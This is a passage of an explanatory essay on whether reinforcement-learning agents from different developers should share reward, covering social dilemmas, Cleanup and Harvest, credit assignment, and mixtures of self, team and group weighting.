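# Whether AI agents built by different developers should share reward

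## Why agents from different developers may not share a goal

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. After each step, an agent receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise its total reward over time. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) classifies settings by how the agents' rewards relate. In cooperative settings all agents receive the same reward, while in competitive settings one agent's gain is another's loss. In mixed-motive settings each agent has its own reward, and the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Researchers often try to get cooperation in mixed-motive settings through reward sharing, which makes an agent's reward depend partly on what the other agents earn.

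In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023) objected that "purely pro-social agents may not be possible" where different manufacturers design the agents, or where a population includes both people and AI systems. Agents in such settings may keep some self-interest. They raise the objection in part of one sentence in their introduction and do not argue for it further. It is easy to supply reasons for it, though some are stronger than others.

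One reason is that a developer (the word used here for what Radke and colleagues call a manufacturer) decides what training rewards only for its own agent. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work as an organisation of up to nine agents, a chief executive and eight specialists, and trained all of them on the organisation's collective reward. They could do this because one company controlled the model that every agent ran on. A developer whose agent meets a competitor's agent can still teach its own agent to value the other's earnings, if it can observe them, but it cannot make the competitor do the same. Even observing those earnings may be difficult. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) point out in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* that in realistic environments the group's reward may be unavailable, for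 example for privacy reasons.

Agents may also lack a shared goal because they act for different principals. An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, which need not be its developer. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a procurement agent negotiating with a supplier's agent. Both principals gain if the deal goes through, but they disagree about the price. Agents from the same developer can also have different principals. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built teams in which every agent ran on the same company's model, but each served a different user and they had no built-in shared goal. "Different manufacturers" is therefore a slightly misleading label for the problem, since two copies of one model can negotiate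 against each other and rival developers can build agents for the same client.

A shared goal is hardest to establish with people, because a developer cannot edit what a person finds rewarding. Radke and colleagues suggest that where developers cannot change rewards directly, as in mixed teams of people and AI, performance incentives might change people's goals instead. This would mean paying people rather than training them.

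Agents from different developers could still share reward if the developers agreed to it or a marketplace required it of every agent it admits, so "may not be possible" is about as strong as the claim should be. The situation it describes is also still emerging. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connected their agents to one another. Their closest commercial example of cross-company bargaining is Pactum, whose agents negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, but the suppliers' side is still human. Radke and colleagues did not test the mixed populations they had in mind. Within each of their experiments, every agent gave the same weights to its own, its team's and the whole group's reward. A follow-up, *Learning to Learn Group Alignment* (2023), adjusted the method to allow for agents whose weights differ.

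### A game with two choices

Radke and colleagues' experiments use a small game in which two agents meet and each either cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by *c* = 1 and raises the other agent's by *b* = 5. Defecting changes neither agent's reward. Each cell below lists the row agent's reward first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | −1, 5 |
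| **Defect** | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent cooperates, an agent earns 5 by defecting and 4 by cooperating. If the other agent defects, the agent earns 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting earns 1 more in either case, so game theorists call it the dominant choice. But if both agents defect, each earns 0, whereas each would have earned 4 if both had cooperated.

Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies where no agent can gain by changing only its own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either agent could raise its reward from 4 to 5 by defecting. Each agent defects because doing so earns it more reward, not out of malice or confusion.

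The game is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of a social dilemma. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) defines a strict social dilemma by three conditions, and the game in the table meets all three. An agent's cooperation raises the group's total whatever the others do (here by 4), each agent still earns more by defecting, and all agents earn more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects. The paper also allows for partial dilemmas, in which an agent earns more by defecting only when the others make certain choices.

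Social dilemmas are a type of mixed-motive game. The economist Thomas Schelling, who introduced the term, explained that it refers to the relationship between the players, who are both partners and competitors. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) quotes him to clarify that the term does not mean a player is unsure what it wants.

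Now suppose both agents train on a shared reward, the average of what the two earn in the game. If both cooperate, each still receives 4. If one cooperates and the other defects, they earn −1 and 5, so each receives 2. If both defect, each receives 0. Cooperating now raises an agent's reward by 2 whatever the other does, so it is the dominant choice. The basic appeal of reward sharing is that it gives self-interested agents a reason to cooperate without changing the rules of the game.

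### Cleanup and Harvest

In the table, an agent cooperates by choosing the row marked "cooperate". Cooperative actions are not labelled so clearly outside textbooks, so most experiments on reward sharing use two simulated worlds in which agents must first discover how to cooperate. In both, agents move around a grid and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. In the usual versions, each agent sees only the squares near it.

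Cleanup has a river and an orchard some distance apart. Waste builds up in the river and slows the growth of apples, which stops entirely once waste covers 40% of the river. In the version by Hughes and colleagues, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and begins with the river already too dirty for apples to grow, so nobody earns anything until somebody cleans. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent at the river can't pick apples. An agent therefore does best to stay in the orchard as long as others clean, but if every agent stays there, none of them earns anything.

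Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) note in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* that in the default settings of a seven-agent version of the game, pollution builds up faster than a single agent can clear it. An agent cleaning alone could work for the whole episode without any benefit, which makes the value of cleaning hard to learn by trial and error.

In Harvest, agents help the group by holding back, instead of by doing work as in Cleanup. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby. In the version by Hughes and colleagues, an empty spot has a 5% chance per step of growing a new apple if three or more apples are close by, 2% if there are two, 0.5% if there is one, and zero if there are none, so a patch that the agents have stripped bare stays bare until the episode ends. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but the group gains if agents leave enough apples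 unpicked.

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) put self-interested learners into an early version of this world. At first the agents wandered at random and the apples stayed plentiful. As the agents got better at picking, their harvest fell, and at its lowest they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when acting randomly. The harvest later recovered because the agents had learned to hit one another with a beam that removed its target from the game for 25 steps, which left fewer agents depleting the apples.

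Group size also affects whether self-interested agents preserve a shared resource. In 2025 experiments by Willis and colleagues, self-interested learners kept the apple-picking game Harvest productive with two to four players, but the harvest collapsed with five to seven. An agent that picks an apple keeps all of it, while the loss from slower regrowth is spread across all players, so the picker's share of that loss shrinks with each player added.

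Cleanup and Harvest were designed as social dilemmas, and measurements in both worlds fitted the definition. Hughes and colleagues blocked some agents from cleaning in Cleanup and others from picking in sparse areas in Harvest, then compared what cooperators and defectors earned as the number of cooperators varied. Neither world reproduces a difference in what the parties care about, because an apple is worth 1 to every agent. A clinic's patients, or a supplier and a retailer, have no such common unit, which limits how directly any figure from Cleanup or Harvest applies to them.

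### Total reward and the equality score

Researchers usually judge a group by two numbers. Total reward is the sum of what all the agents earn (some papers report the average per agent, which ranks results the same way when the number of agents is fixed). The equality score describes how evenly the agents' earnings fall. It is one minus the Gini index, a measure of inequality that economists apply to incomes. For *N* agents with rewards *R*₁ to *R*ₙ, Perolat and colleagues write it as

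$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |R_i - R_j|}{2N \sum_{i} R_i}$$

The numerator is the sum of the gaps between every pair of agents, and the denominator scales it by the group's total. If all agents earn the same positive amount, the gaps are zero and the score is 1. If one agent out of five takes every apple, the score is 0.2, and this worst case approaches 0 as the group grows. In the two-choice game, mutual cooperation has a total of 8 and an equality score of 1. When one agent exploits the other, the total is 4 and the score is 0.25.

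A group of agents can earn a high total that is divided very unevenly. McKee and colleagues trained some populations to favour other agents' earnings over their own, and others to be indifferent to them. In a version of Harvest, the altruists collected far more than the selfish populations, about 1,553 against 588, but their equality score was only 0.29, against 0.90. Most of the altruists had specialised in supporting the group while a few took the proceeds. A single owner of all the agents could be content with this result, but thirty separate principals probably would not be.

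### Weighting and transfer

"Reward sharing" covers two practices that look identical when written down. In reward weighting, a developer changes the number its agent receives in training so that the agent learns to value what others earn, but nothing is transferred between the parties. In reward transfer, the parties arrange for part of what one agent earns to go to another.

When agent A cooperates and agent B defects in the two-choice game, A gets −1 and B gets 5. With half-and-half weighting, each agent is trained on half its own reward plus half the other's, so both receive a training signal of 2. But A's principal has still lost 1, and B's principal still has 5. With a half-and-half transfer, each party hands over half of its result, whether a gain or a loss. A net 3 passes from B to A, and both parties actually end with 2.

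A learning algorithm receives the same reward of 2 under weighting or transfer. An experiment on one practice can therefore provide good evidence about whether agents learn to cooperate under the other, but much less evidence about whether anyone would accept the arrangement. McKee and colleagues borrow two terms from social psychology. The "given matrix" is the set of payoffs that a game's rules lay down, and the "effective matrix" is those payoffs as a player values them. Weighting changes only the effective matrix, while transfer changes what the parties actually receive.

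Weighting requires a developer willing to build an agent that sometimes gives up its own principal's gains, and it requires access to the other agents' rewards during training. Willis and colleagues (2023) object that it may not be rational for independent, self-interested agents to adopt such built-in motives. Transfer works with entirely selfish agents, but it requires a currency that all parties value equally and a binding agreement, such as a legal contract or code that makes the payment automatically.

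Training an agent to value other agents' rewards does not transfer anything between their principals, and confusing the two can distort a measure of equality. Radke and colleagues compute their equality score from rewards after sharing, so when all six of their Cleanup agents train on the group's average reward, the score is 1 by definition. In the run they describe, two agents picked over 700 apples each while the other four cleaned the river. If the cleaners picked nothing, an equality score based on apples would be about one third. The pickers did not hand over any apples, so if each agent had worked for a different principal, four of the six principals would have received next to nothing.

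Researchers have given four main answers to how much reward agents should share. The simplest is to train every agent on one common reward, so that no agent can gain at the group's expense. Radke and colleagues would have each agent divide its concern between itself, its team and everyone, citing evidence that some self-interest can raise the group's total reward. Willis and colleagues look for the least sharing that still makes cooperation each agent's best choice, and would let agents keep the rest of their reward. Others would keep rewards separate and rely on payments, contracts and reciprocity to make cooperation worthwhile.

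## The case for one common reward

A developer who controls every agent in a group can remove their conflicts of interest by giving each agent the group's total reward as its own. No agent can then gain by departing alone from the joint behaviour that earns the highest total, because its own reward is that total. The group's best joint behaviour is therefore an equilibrium in every game, however strong the temptation to defect was under separate rewards.

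In the two-choice game, sharing reward made cooperation the dominant choice, and this result depends little on the particular numbers. Each act of cooperation gives the other agent *b* and takes *c* from the cooperator, which adds *b* − *c* to the total. An agent on a common reward therefore does best to cooperate whenever *b* is greater than *c*.

When agents share reward fully, none can profit at another's expense, so the developer needs no contracts or punishments. The developer also doesn't have to estimate how tempting defection will be in each new situation, which is necessary when choosing a partial degree of sharing.

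The guarantee has a gap, though. Worse joint behaviours can be equilibria as well, and learning agents may settle on one of those.

### Early experiments

The stag hunt is the standard game for studying this problem. Two players each choose between hunting a stag and foraging for mushrooms. Foraging gives a safe reward. Hunting gives a larger one if both players hunt, but a lone hunter gets hurt. Hunting together and foraging together are both equilibria, even when each player cares only about itself. Self-interested learners often end up foraging, because a little doubt that the partner will hunt makes hunting look too risky.

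Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied whether pro-social agents, which value their partner's reward as well as their own, do better. Their agents maximised (1 − α) times their own reward plus α times their partner's, so α = 0.5 amounts to a common reward. An agent hunts if it puts the chance that its partner will hunt above some threshold *p*\*. If hunting together pays *h*, hunting alone pays *g* and foraging always pays *f*, the threshold is

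$$p^* = \frac{(1-\alpha)(f-g)}{h-g}$$

If *h* = 2, *f* = 1 and *g* = −2, a self-interested agent hunts only if it is more than 75% sure that its partner will hunt. At α = 0.5, it needs to be only 37.5% sure. Foraging together is still an equilibrium, but agents are less likely to settle on it.

To test this in simulation, Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs of learners for 400 rounds, with 300 repetitions, and varied the penalty for hunting alone. Pro-social pairs settled on hunting more often than selfish ones, and making one agent in a pair pro-social worked almost as well as changing both. The pattern broadly held in three grid games and a modified Atari Pong, where agents had to learn whole sequences of moves. It did not hold in a five-player game whose payoff depends on the least effort by any player, where even groups of only pro-social agents coordinated poorly. An agent that tries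 harder alone adds to the group's costs without raising the minimum, so a common reward gives it no reason to try harder before the others do.

Stag hunts are a fairly easy test, since a self-interested agent already prefers to hunt if its partner does. In Cleanup and Harvest, an agent gains by defecting even when others cooperate. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained groups of five agents in both worlds and added to each agent's own reward a fraction η of what the other four earned. At η = 0 the agents are self-interested, and at η = 1 they share fully. The researchers tried values from 0 to 2 and found that 0.85 was best in both worlds. Groups trained with it earned more in total than self-interested ones. This is slightly less than full sharing, and Radke and colleagues later found a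 mixture that beat full sharing in Cleanup. But Jaques and colleagues varied several other settings in the same search and ran each of the best combinations only five times, so their result is weak evidence on whether 0.85 is better than 1.

The most prominent success of full sharing is OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes fight each other. In April 2019 it beat OG, then the world champions, in two straight games. OpenAI explains in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that a setting named "team spirit", τ, controlled how far each hero shared in its teammates' rewards. Hero *i* received

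$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar{\rho}$$

where ρ*ᵢ* is what the hero earned itself and ρ̄ is the team's average. Suppose one hero earns 1 and its teammates earn nothing. At τ = 0.3 the earner receives 0.76 and each teammate 0.06. At τ = 1 all five receive 0.2.

OpenAI raised team spirit, the degree to which heroes shared reward, from 0.3 to 1 during training. It wanted the heroes to act for the team, but found that sharing made the learning signal noisier while they were still learning basic skills. In small-scale comparisons of early training, no sharing worked best at the very start, but 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. OpenAI expected 1 to be best later on but did not test this. A second training run matched the original system's skill when its team spirit had reached only 0.8. OpenAI Five is therefore good evidence that agents can reach the highest level of play on a common reward, but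 much weaker evidence that raising team spirit from 0.8 to 1 helped.

### Lazy agents and credit assignment

The noise that OpenAI ran into arises because it is hard to work out whose action caused a shared reward, a problem called credit assignment. If five Cleanup agents train on their average reward, each apple gives every agent 0.2, whoever picked it. An agent that walks into a wall while a teammate picks three apples receives 0.6, as if walking into the wall had earned it. Such coincidences cancel out over many episodes, but in a larger group more of each agent's reward comes from what others did, and learning takes longer.

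When Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) had a single central learner control two agents and trained it on their joint reward, one agent became active and the other did almost nothing. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* calls this the "lazy agent" problem and gives the example of a two-player football team rewarded for goals. Once one player shoots better than the other, the team does worse on average when the weaker player shoots, so the weaker player learns to avoid shooting and never gets the practice it needs.

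Unlike a free-rider, who gains by shirking, a lazy agent on a common reward loses along with everyone else if its work would have helped. Defenders of common reward can therefore treat laziness as a learning failure and fix it by giving each agent a clearer signal, without changing the group's goal.

One such signal is the difference reward, which compares what happened with what would have happened without the agent's action. The developer first computes the group's reward *G* for the actions that all the agents took, then replaces one agent's action with a default action, leaves the others' actions alone and computes the group's reward again. The agent receives the difference:

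$$D_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(\text{default}, a_{-i})$$

Suppose the default action in the two-choice game is to defect. If agent A and its partner both cooperate, the total is 8, and it would be 4 without A's cooperation, so A's difference reward is 4. If A cooperates and the partner defects, the totals are 4 and 0, and A again receives 4. If A defects, it receives 0. A's difference reward in this game therefore depends only on its own choice, while the group's total also depends on the partner's.

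Agents that pursue difference rewards still serve the group. A's action does not affect the term that the developer subtracts, so any change in that action that raises A's difference reward raises the group's total by the same amount. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes the method's drawbacks. The developer needs either the complete reward function or a simulator that can return to an earlier moment, and has to choose a sensible default action. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) proposes drawing the default at random from the agent's own past actions, which also works for continuous actions such as a steering angle.

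Sunehag and colleagues' remedy, value decomposition, avoids these reruns by learning how to split the team's value among the agents. Each agent has its own network, which estimates the value of each action from that agent's observations. In training, the algorithm adds the agents' estimates together, compares the sum with the team's actual and expected future reward, and corrects all the networks at once. Afterwards, each agent takes the action its network rates highest. A sum is largest when each of its parts is largest, so these separate choices also maximise the estimated value for the team. In the two-choice game, the networks could fit the totals exactly by assigning 4 to cooperation and 0 to defection. On a set of two-player maze tasks, Sunehag and colleagues found that decomposition did much better than a central learner or agents that each learned separately from the joint reward.

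But a sum cannot represent every game. In the stag hunt above, the total is 4 if both agents hunt, −1 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Hunting adds 5 to the total if the partner hunts but subtracts 3 if the partner forages, so no single number can represent its value. *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes a looser condition, used by the later method QMIX, that the team's value must never fall when one agent's own value rises. The stag hunt breaks that condition too, because the better choice depends on what the partner does.

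*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) tested how much these repairs help by training teams of eight simulated hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft to fight fires. The simulator can replay any moment with the same random events, so it can measure exactly how much burning one agent's action prevented in that step. With the learning algorithm held fixed, difference rewards cut the burn score, which reflects how much of the map burned and for how long, from 26.6% under a shared reward to 20.9%. They also beat a local reward, given for treating cells on or beside the fire, in all eight pairs of matched runs. This supports the defenders' position, since individual feedback worked best when it measured what an agent contributed to the common goal.

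Moghaddasi also found that teams did no better than under a shared reward when a neural network estimated each agent's credit from experience, without replays. Four of these networks predicted the team's results well but overstated the effect of individual actions by a factor of 9 to 42. Moghaddasi did not test value decomposition, but the result suggests that developers should be wary of learned credit estimates when they cannot replay events.

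Replaying is easier with language-model agents because a developer can restore the text the agents have written so far. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies difference rewards to these agents by removing one from a collaboration and scoring the result again. This extra effort isn't always necessary. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several agents pass their findings to another that writes the final report, and a plain shared reward was enough to train the team. When the researchers removed one agent's findings, the report writer received an unfamiliar kind of input, so the change in score reflected both how useful the missing findings were and how well the writer handled that input.

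### A high total with unequal shares

Better credit assignment does much less to reduce inequality. In the runs by Jaques and colleagues, groups trained on collective reward divided their earnings very unevenly, much as McKee and colleagues' altruists later did. In every Cleanup solution with a collective return above 20, at least one agent failed to earn a positive return. A collective return of 20 is low, given that self-interested agents in the same paper reached 89. Jaques and colleagues also found Harvest runs with a very high total in which one agent had never learned to pick apples. The group did well because fewer agents were depleting the supply. The researchers excluded such runs from their main results.

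Inequality is a failure of the learning algorithm only if the group could have earned as much with a fairer division. Under a common reward, a total of 100 apples counts the same whether five agents get 20 each or one agent gets them all. If Cleanup is most productive when some agents clean all the time, a better learning algorithm will find that arrangement more reliably. A developer who wants to avoid that arrangement has to change the common goal or give the agents' own interests some weight in training.

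Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, do the latter by changing how agents learn. Learning algorithms usually improve an agent by following a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the agent's parameters. Li and colleagues' method, Altruistic Gradient Adjustment, replaces it with

$$\tilde{\xi} = \xi_c + \lambda\,(\xi + H_c^{T}\xi_c)$$

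The first term, ξ*c*, is the gradient of the group's objective, and ξ contains each agent's gradient for its own objective. The last term uses the curvature of the group's objective, *Hc*, to calculate how the group's gradient is changing. At each step the algorithm computes all three terms, chooses the sign of λ, and then updates every agent. Near a point where the group's gradient is zero, the right sign moves learning towards the point if it is stable and away from it if it is not. Li and colleagues prove that this works only in the neighbourhood of such points.

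In a two-player example, following the group's gradient alone reached the highest total reward, but one player's reward rose and fell repeatedly along the way. The adjusted method raised the total more slowly and kept that player's reward close to its peak. The gains were small in a simple public goods game, where each player decides how much to pay into a shared pot. Over 50 runs, the adjusted method averaged a total of 2.90 out of a possible 3, compared with 2.81 for the group's gradient alone, and its equality score was 0.96, compared with 0.94.

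The results look more impressive in Cleanup, where the method earned about 56% more than its closest rival and had an equality score of 0.96, against 0.84 for self-interested learners. But these figures come from three runs, and Li and colleagues had added a term for fair division to the group's objective, so the gradient adjustment may not explain all of the improvement. They also set λ to 100, which by their formula gives the agents' own gradients a hundred times the weight of the group's. That is far from a pure common reward.

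### One party sets every reward

The case for common reward depends on one party being able to set every agent's reward. If even one agent keeps its own reward, the equilibrium argument fails. In the two-choice game, an agent trained on the total reward cooperates whatever its partner does, so a self-interested partner defects and earns 5 while the cooperator loses 1. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge that a partner may exploit a pro-social agent this way in a social dilemma.

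The repairs require even more control than the common reward does. To compute difference rewards, a developer must work out what the whole group would have earned under different actions. Value decomposition trains the agents' networks together, although the agents can act separately afterward. Li and colleagues' method uses the gradients of every agent's objective. OpenAI had this access because it built all five heroes on its team. Rival developers would first have to agree to pool their agents' rewards, and most of the repairs would also require them to train their agents together.

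## The case for dividing reward between self, team and everyone

An agent can also give weight to the group's reward while still valuing its own. Radke and colleagues call an agent's mixture of these interests its credo. They drew partly on organisational psychology, which studies how people in companies, armies and sports clubs balance their own goals against those of their team and the whole organisation. A developer can set a credo that leaves an agent some self-interest, so this approach might suit groups in which full sharing is impossible.

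### How a credo sets an agent's reward

When each agent belongs to one team, its credo consists of three weights that add up to one:

$$\mathbf{cr}_i = \langle \psi_i, \phi_i, \omega_i \rangle$$

The first weight, ψ, applies to the agent's own reward, φ to its team's average reward and ω to the average across the whole system. For agent *i* in a team *T*, within a population of *N* agents, the training reward is

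$$R_i^{cr} = \psi_i R_i + \phi_i \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{j \in T} R_j + \omega_i \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_j$$

A credo of ⟨1, 0, 0⟩ makes an agent purely self-interested, and ⟨0, 0, 1⟩ gives it a common reward. The team average and the average over everyone both include the agent's own reward, so an agent that puts no weight on itself still earns something from its own work.

Suppose six agents form three teams of two. The first agent picks 2 apples, its teammate picks 10, and the other four pick 12 between them. The first agent's team averages 6 apples per agent, and the whole system averages 4. With a credo of ⟨0.2, 0, 0.8⟩, the first agent receives 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.6. With ⟨0.2, 0.8, 0⟩, it receives 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.2.

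An agent learns from changes in its reward, so it also matters how much one more apple is worth to it, depending on who picks the apple:

| Credo (self, team, system) | Agent picks it | Teammate picks it | Another team picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨0, 0, 1⟩ | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| ⟨0.2, 0, 0.8⟩ | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| ⟨0.2, 0.8, 0⟩ | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

Moving a fifth of the weight from the system to the agent itself doubles the agent's reward from its own apple, and the agent still gets some reward from everyone else's.

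### Six agents in Cleanup

Radke and colleagues tested credos in Cleanup, the game in which agents must clean a river for apples to grow, with six agents in three teams of two. They varied the weights in steps of 0.2, which gives 21 possible credos. In each run, all six agents had the same credo, which stayed fixed. They ran each credo eight times with different random seeds, for 160 million steps per run, and measured results over the last quarter of training.

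| Credo (self, team, system) | Mean reward per agent | Typical division of labour |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨0, 0, 1⟩ | 230.3 | 4 cleaners, 2 pickers |
| ⟨0.2, 0, 0.8⟩ | 305.5 | 2 cleaners, 4 pickers |
| ⟨0.2, 0.8, 0⟩ | 299.4 | 2 cleaners, 4 pickers |
| ⟨0.4, 0.6, 0⟩ | 249.8 | fewer than 2 full-time cleaners |

When all agents have the same credo, sharing moves reward between them without adding any, so these averages reflect what the group actually earned. Purely self-interested agents earned the least.

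The populations differed in how they divided the work. Two full-time cleaners could keep the river clean enough to supply four pickers, but the fully sharing agents used four cleaners, which left only two to pick. With ⟨0.2, 0.8, 0⟩, two of the three teams learned to split into a cleaner and a picker, while both members of the third picked apples. With more self-interest, at ⟨0.4, 0.6, 0⟩, only one team made that split properly, and the other teams tried to rely on its cleaning.

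The gain did not require agents to put weight on their own reward. Of the five credos that beat full sharing by at least 30%, two, ⟨0, 1, 0⟩ and ⟨0, 0.8, 0.2⟩, gave it no weight. Agents with those two credos shared mainly with one teammate instead of with five other agents. The result therefore supports sharing less widely at least as much as it supports self-interest.

The 33% gain may be exaggerated because it comes from picking the best of 21 credos, although five credos had similar results, which is unlikely to be a fluke. The illustrated runs may also be better than average. In the run for ⟨0.2, 0, 0.8⟩, four pickers collected about 600 apples each, which would average 400 across six agents, well above the 305.5 reported for that credo.

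### Why full sharing earned less

If the fully sharing agents had learned perfectly, no other credo could have beaten them on total reward, because they were training to maximise that total. A credo doesn't change the map or the available actions, so the fully sharing agents could also have used two cleaners and four pickers, and each would have received about 305 instead of 230. The 33% gain therefore shows that learning failed under full sharing, not that the common goal was flawed. In the much simpler prisoner's dilemma, where an agent only has to choose to cooperate, Radke and colleagues found that full sharing reached the highest possible total.

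The paper gives two explanations for the failure in Cleanup. The first is that the cleaners received so much from the two pickers that they lost any reason to learn picking. This can't be quite right, since an agent on a common reward gains from anything that raises the total, however much it already receives. The second, offered as a hypothesis, is that credit assignment gets harder as more agents share. This fits the numbers better, since a cleaner that tries picking under full sharing gets a reward of only 0.17 for each apple.

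The strength of this signal is only part of the explanation. A credo of ⟨0.4, 0, 0.6⟩ gives an agent 0.5 for its own apple, but it was not among the five best. An agent also needs to get enough reward from other agents' apples to keep cleaning.

Later experiments support the view that learning is at fault. For *Learning to Learn Group Alignment*, Radke and a colleague ran the same learning algorithm on a newer version of its software library and trained the agents for twice as long. The fully sharing agents now settled on three cleaners and three pickers, and earned 264 each. Their goal had not changed, so the difference must come from how they learned.

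Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) also found that partial sharing beat a common reward in Cleanup, using *SocialJax*, a set of fast simulations of social dilemmas. They varied how much an agent gains from another agent's apple relative to its own, from 0 for self-interested agents to 1 for a common reward. Returns peaked at a ratio of 0.5, which they linked to credit assignment. A credo of ⟨0.2, 0, 0.8⟩ has a ratio of 0.4, so two separate experiments point to a similar degree of sharing.

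If learning methods improve, full sharing should catch up on total reward, and partial sharing could at best match it. A developer who controls every agent and cares only about the total would then have no reason to prefer a mixed credo. Any argument for a mixed credo would have to be based on how evenly the agents earn reward, or on practical obstacles to full sharing.

### What better credit assignment changes

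Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman (2021), in *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, looked at both total reward and fairness. Their method, BAROCCO, gives each agent two separate estimates of how good an action is. One predicts the agent's own future reward, and the other predicts the action's contribution to the group, using existing methods for credit assignment. In one version of the method, the agent chooses the action with the highest mixture of the two:

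$$Q_i = (1-\lambda)\,Q_i^{\text{self}} + \lambda\,Q_i^{\text{group}}$$

Mixing individual and group reward has been tested in Eldorado, a survival game in which two agents gather food and water and can attack each other to steal supplies. With one type of learning algorithm, when agents were rewarded only for the group's results (λ = 1), one agent ended up collecting all the resources. Weighting individual and group reward equally (λ = 0.5) avoided this and gave the longest total survival. With another type of algorithm, agents at λ = 1 learned to share and survive, and lowering λ made them do slightly worse. Since the game and the goal were the same, the advantage of partial self-interest depended on the learning method. However, each setting was run only three times.

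In Harvest, where agents must leave some apples unpicked so that more grow, λ = 1 gave the highest total with both types of algorithm, but the agents could end up dividing the apples unfairly. With the second type, lowering λ to 0.9 reduced the total slightly and made the division considerably fairer. Agents trained on the plain sum of everyone's rewards collected more apples than agents trained with any of the more elaborate methods, so better credit assignment did not guarantee a better result.

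Unfairness would remain even if agents learned perfectly, as a small example shows. Ivanov and colleagues modified the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation gives each player 10, but the second player can also sacrifice itself, getting nothing while the other gets 21. Sacrifice raises the total from 20 to 21, so an agent that maximises the total always chooses it. In their simulations, both agents defected when λ was 0.3 or less, and both cooperated from 0.4 to 0.8. At 0.9 and above, the second agent sacrificed itself. If the two agents have different principals, the second agent's principal would want it to cooperate but not to give up its own 10 points to raise the total by one.

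The credos in Cleanup had a similar benefit. If four agents pick equal numbers of apples and two pick none, the equality score for the apples themselves is about two thirds, twice the score for the fully sharing run, in which only two agents picked. The two cleaners' principals would still have received nothing.

### Individual preferences in a shared task

Three years before the credo experiments, Durugkar, Liebman and Stone (2020), in *Balancing Individual Preferences and Shared Objectives in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, had found that agents can do better at a shared task when they don't pursue it single-mindedly. Their agents all receive the same reward for the task, but each also has its own preference about how to do it, like musicians in an ensemble. Agent *k* trains on

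$$R_{k,e} = \alpha_k R_e + (1-\alpha_k) R_k$$

where *R*ₑ is the task reward and *R*ₖ is a reward for acting as the agent prefers. At α = 1 the agent cares only about the task.

In one test, four predators had to surround a prey on a grid. The researchers gave each predator a preferred style of hunting and searched for good values of α over 34 training runs. The best values were about 0.15, 0.09, 0.19 and 0.35, so the agents gave most weight to their own preferences. They caught the prey in 17.68 steps on average, more than twice as good as the strongest baseline. In the other test, four agents each played one note at a time and had to form valid chords. The best values were higher, at 0.98, 0.69, 0.95 and 0.49, and the agents scored more than three times as well as agents that cared only about the task.

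Durugkar and colleagues also worked out how much weight on preferences a group can tolerate. Suppose that an agent would gain *g* in its own preference by departing from the best joint action, and that its departure would cost the task *l*. The best joint action is an equilibrium if, for every agent,

$$\alpha > \frac{g}{g+l}$$

If departing would gain the agent 1 and reduce the task reward by 3, α only has to exceed 0.25. The inequality explains why preferences might do no harm, but not why they would help. Durugkar and colleagues point out this gap between their theory and their results but do not resolve it.

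This may be partly because the preferences helped the agents learn. The predators received the task reward only at the end of an episode, whereas a preference could reward an agent at every step. Three of the four hunting styles also came from existing strategies that could already catch the prey, so a preference for one of them was in effect a hint about how to do the task. But the fourth style consisted of random moves, and it is harder to explain why a mixture still beat caring only about the task in that case.

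These preferences also differ from the self-interest that concerned Radke and colleagues. Unlike an agent haggling over a price, a predator that likes to approach from the left doesn't gain at the others' expense. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how much self-interest a group can tolerate when its members compete for the proceeds.

### How many agents should share

Later in 2023, *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, by Radke, Larson and colleagues, offered a theory of why sharing reward with a few agents can work better than sharing it with many. In this theory, adding teammates has both a benefit and a drawback.

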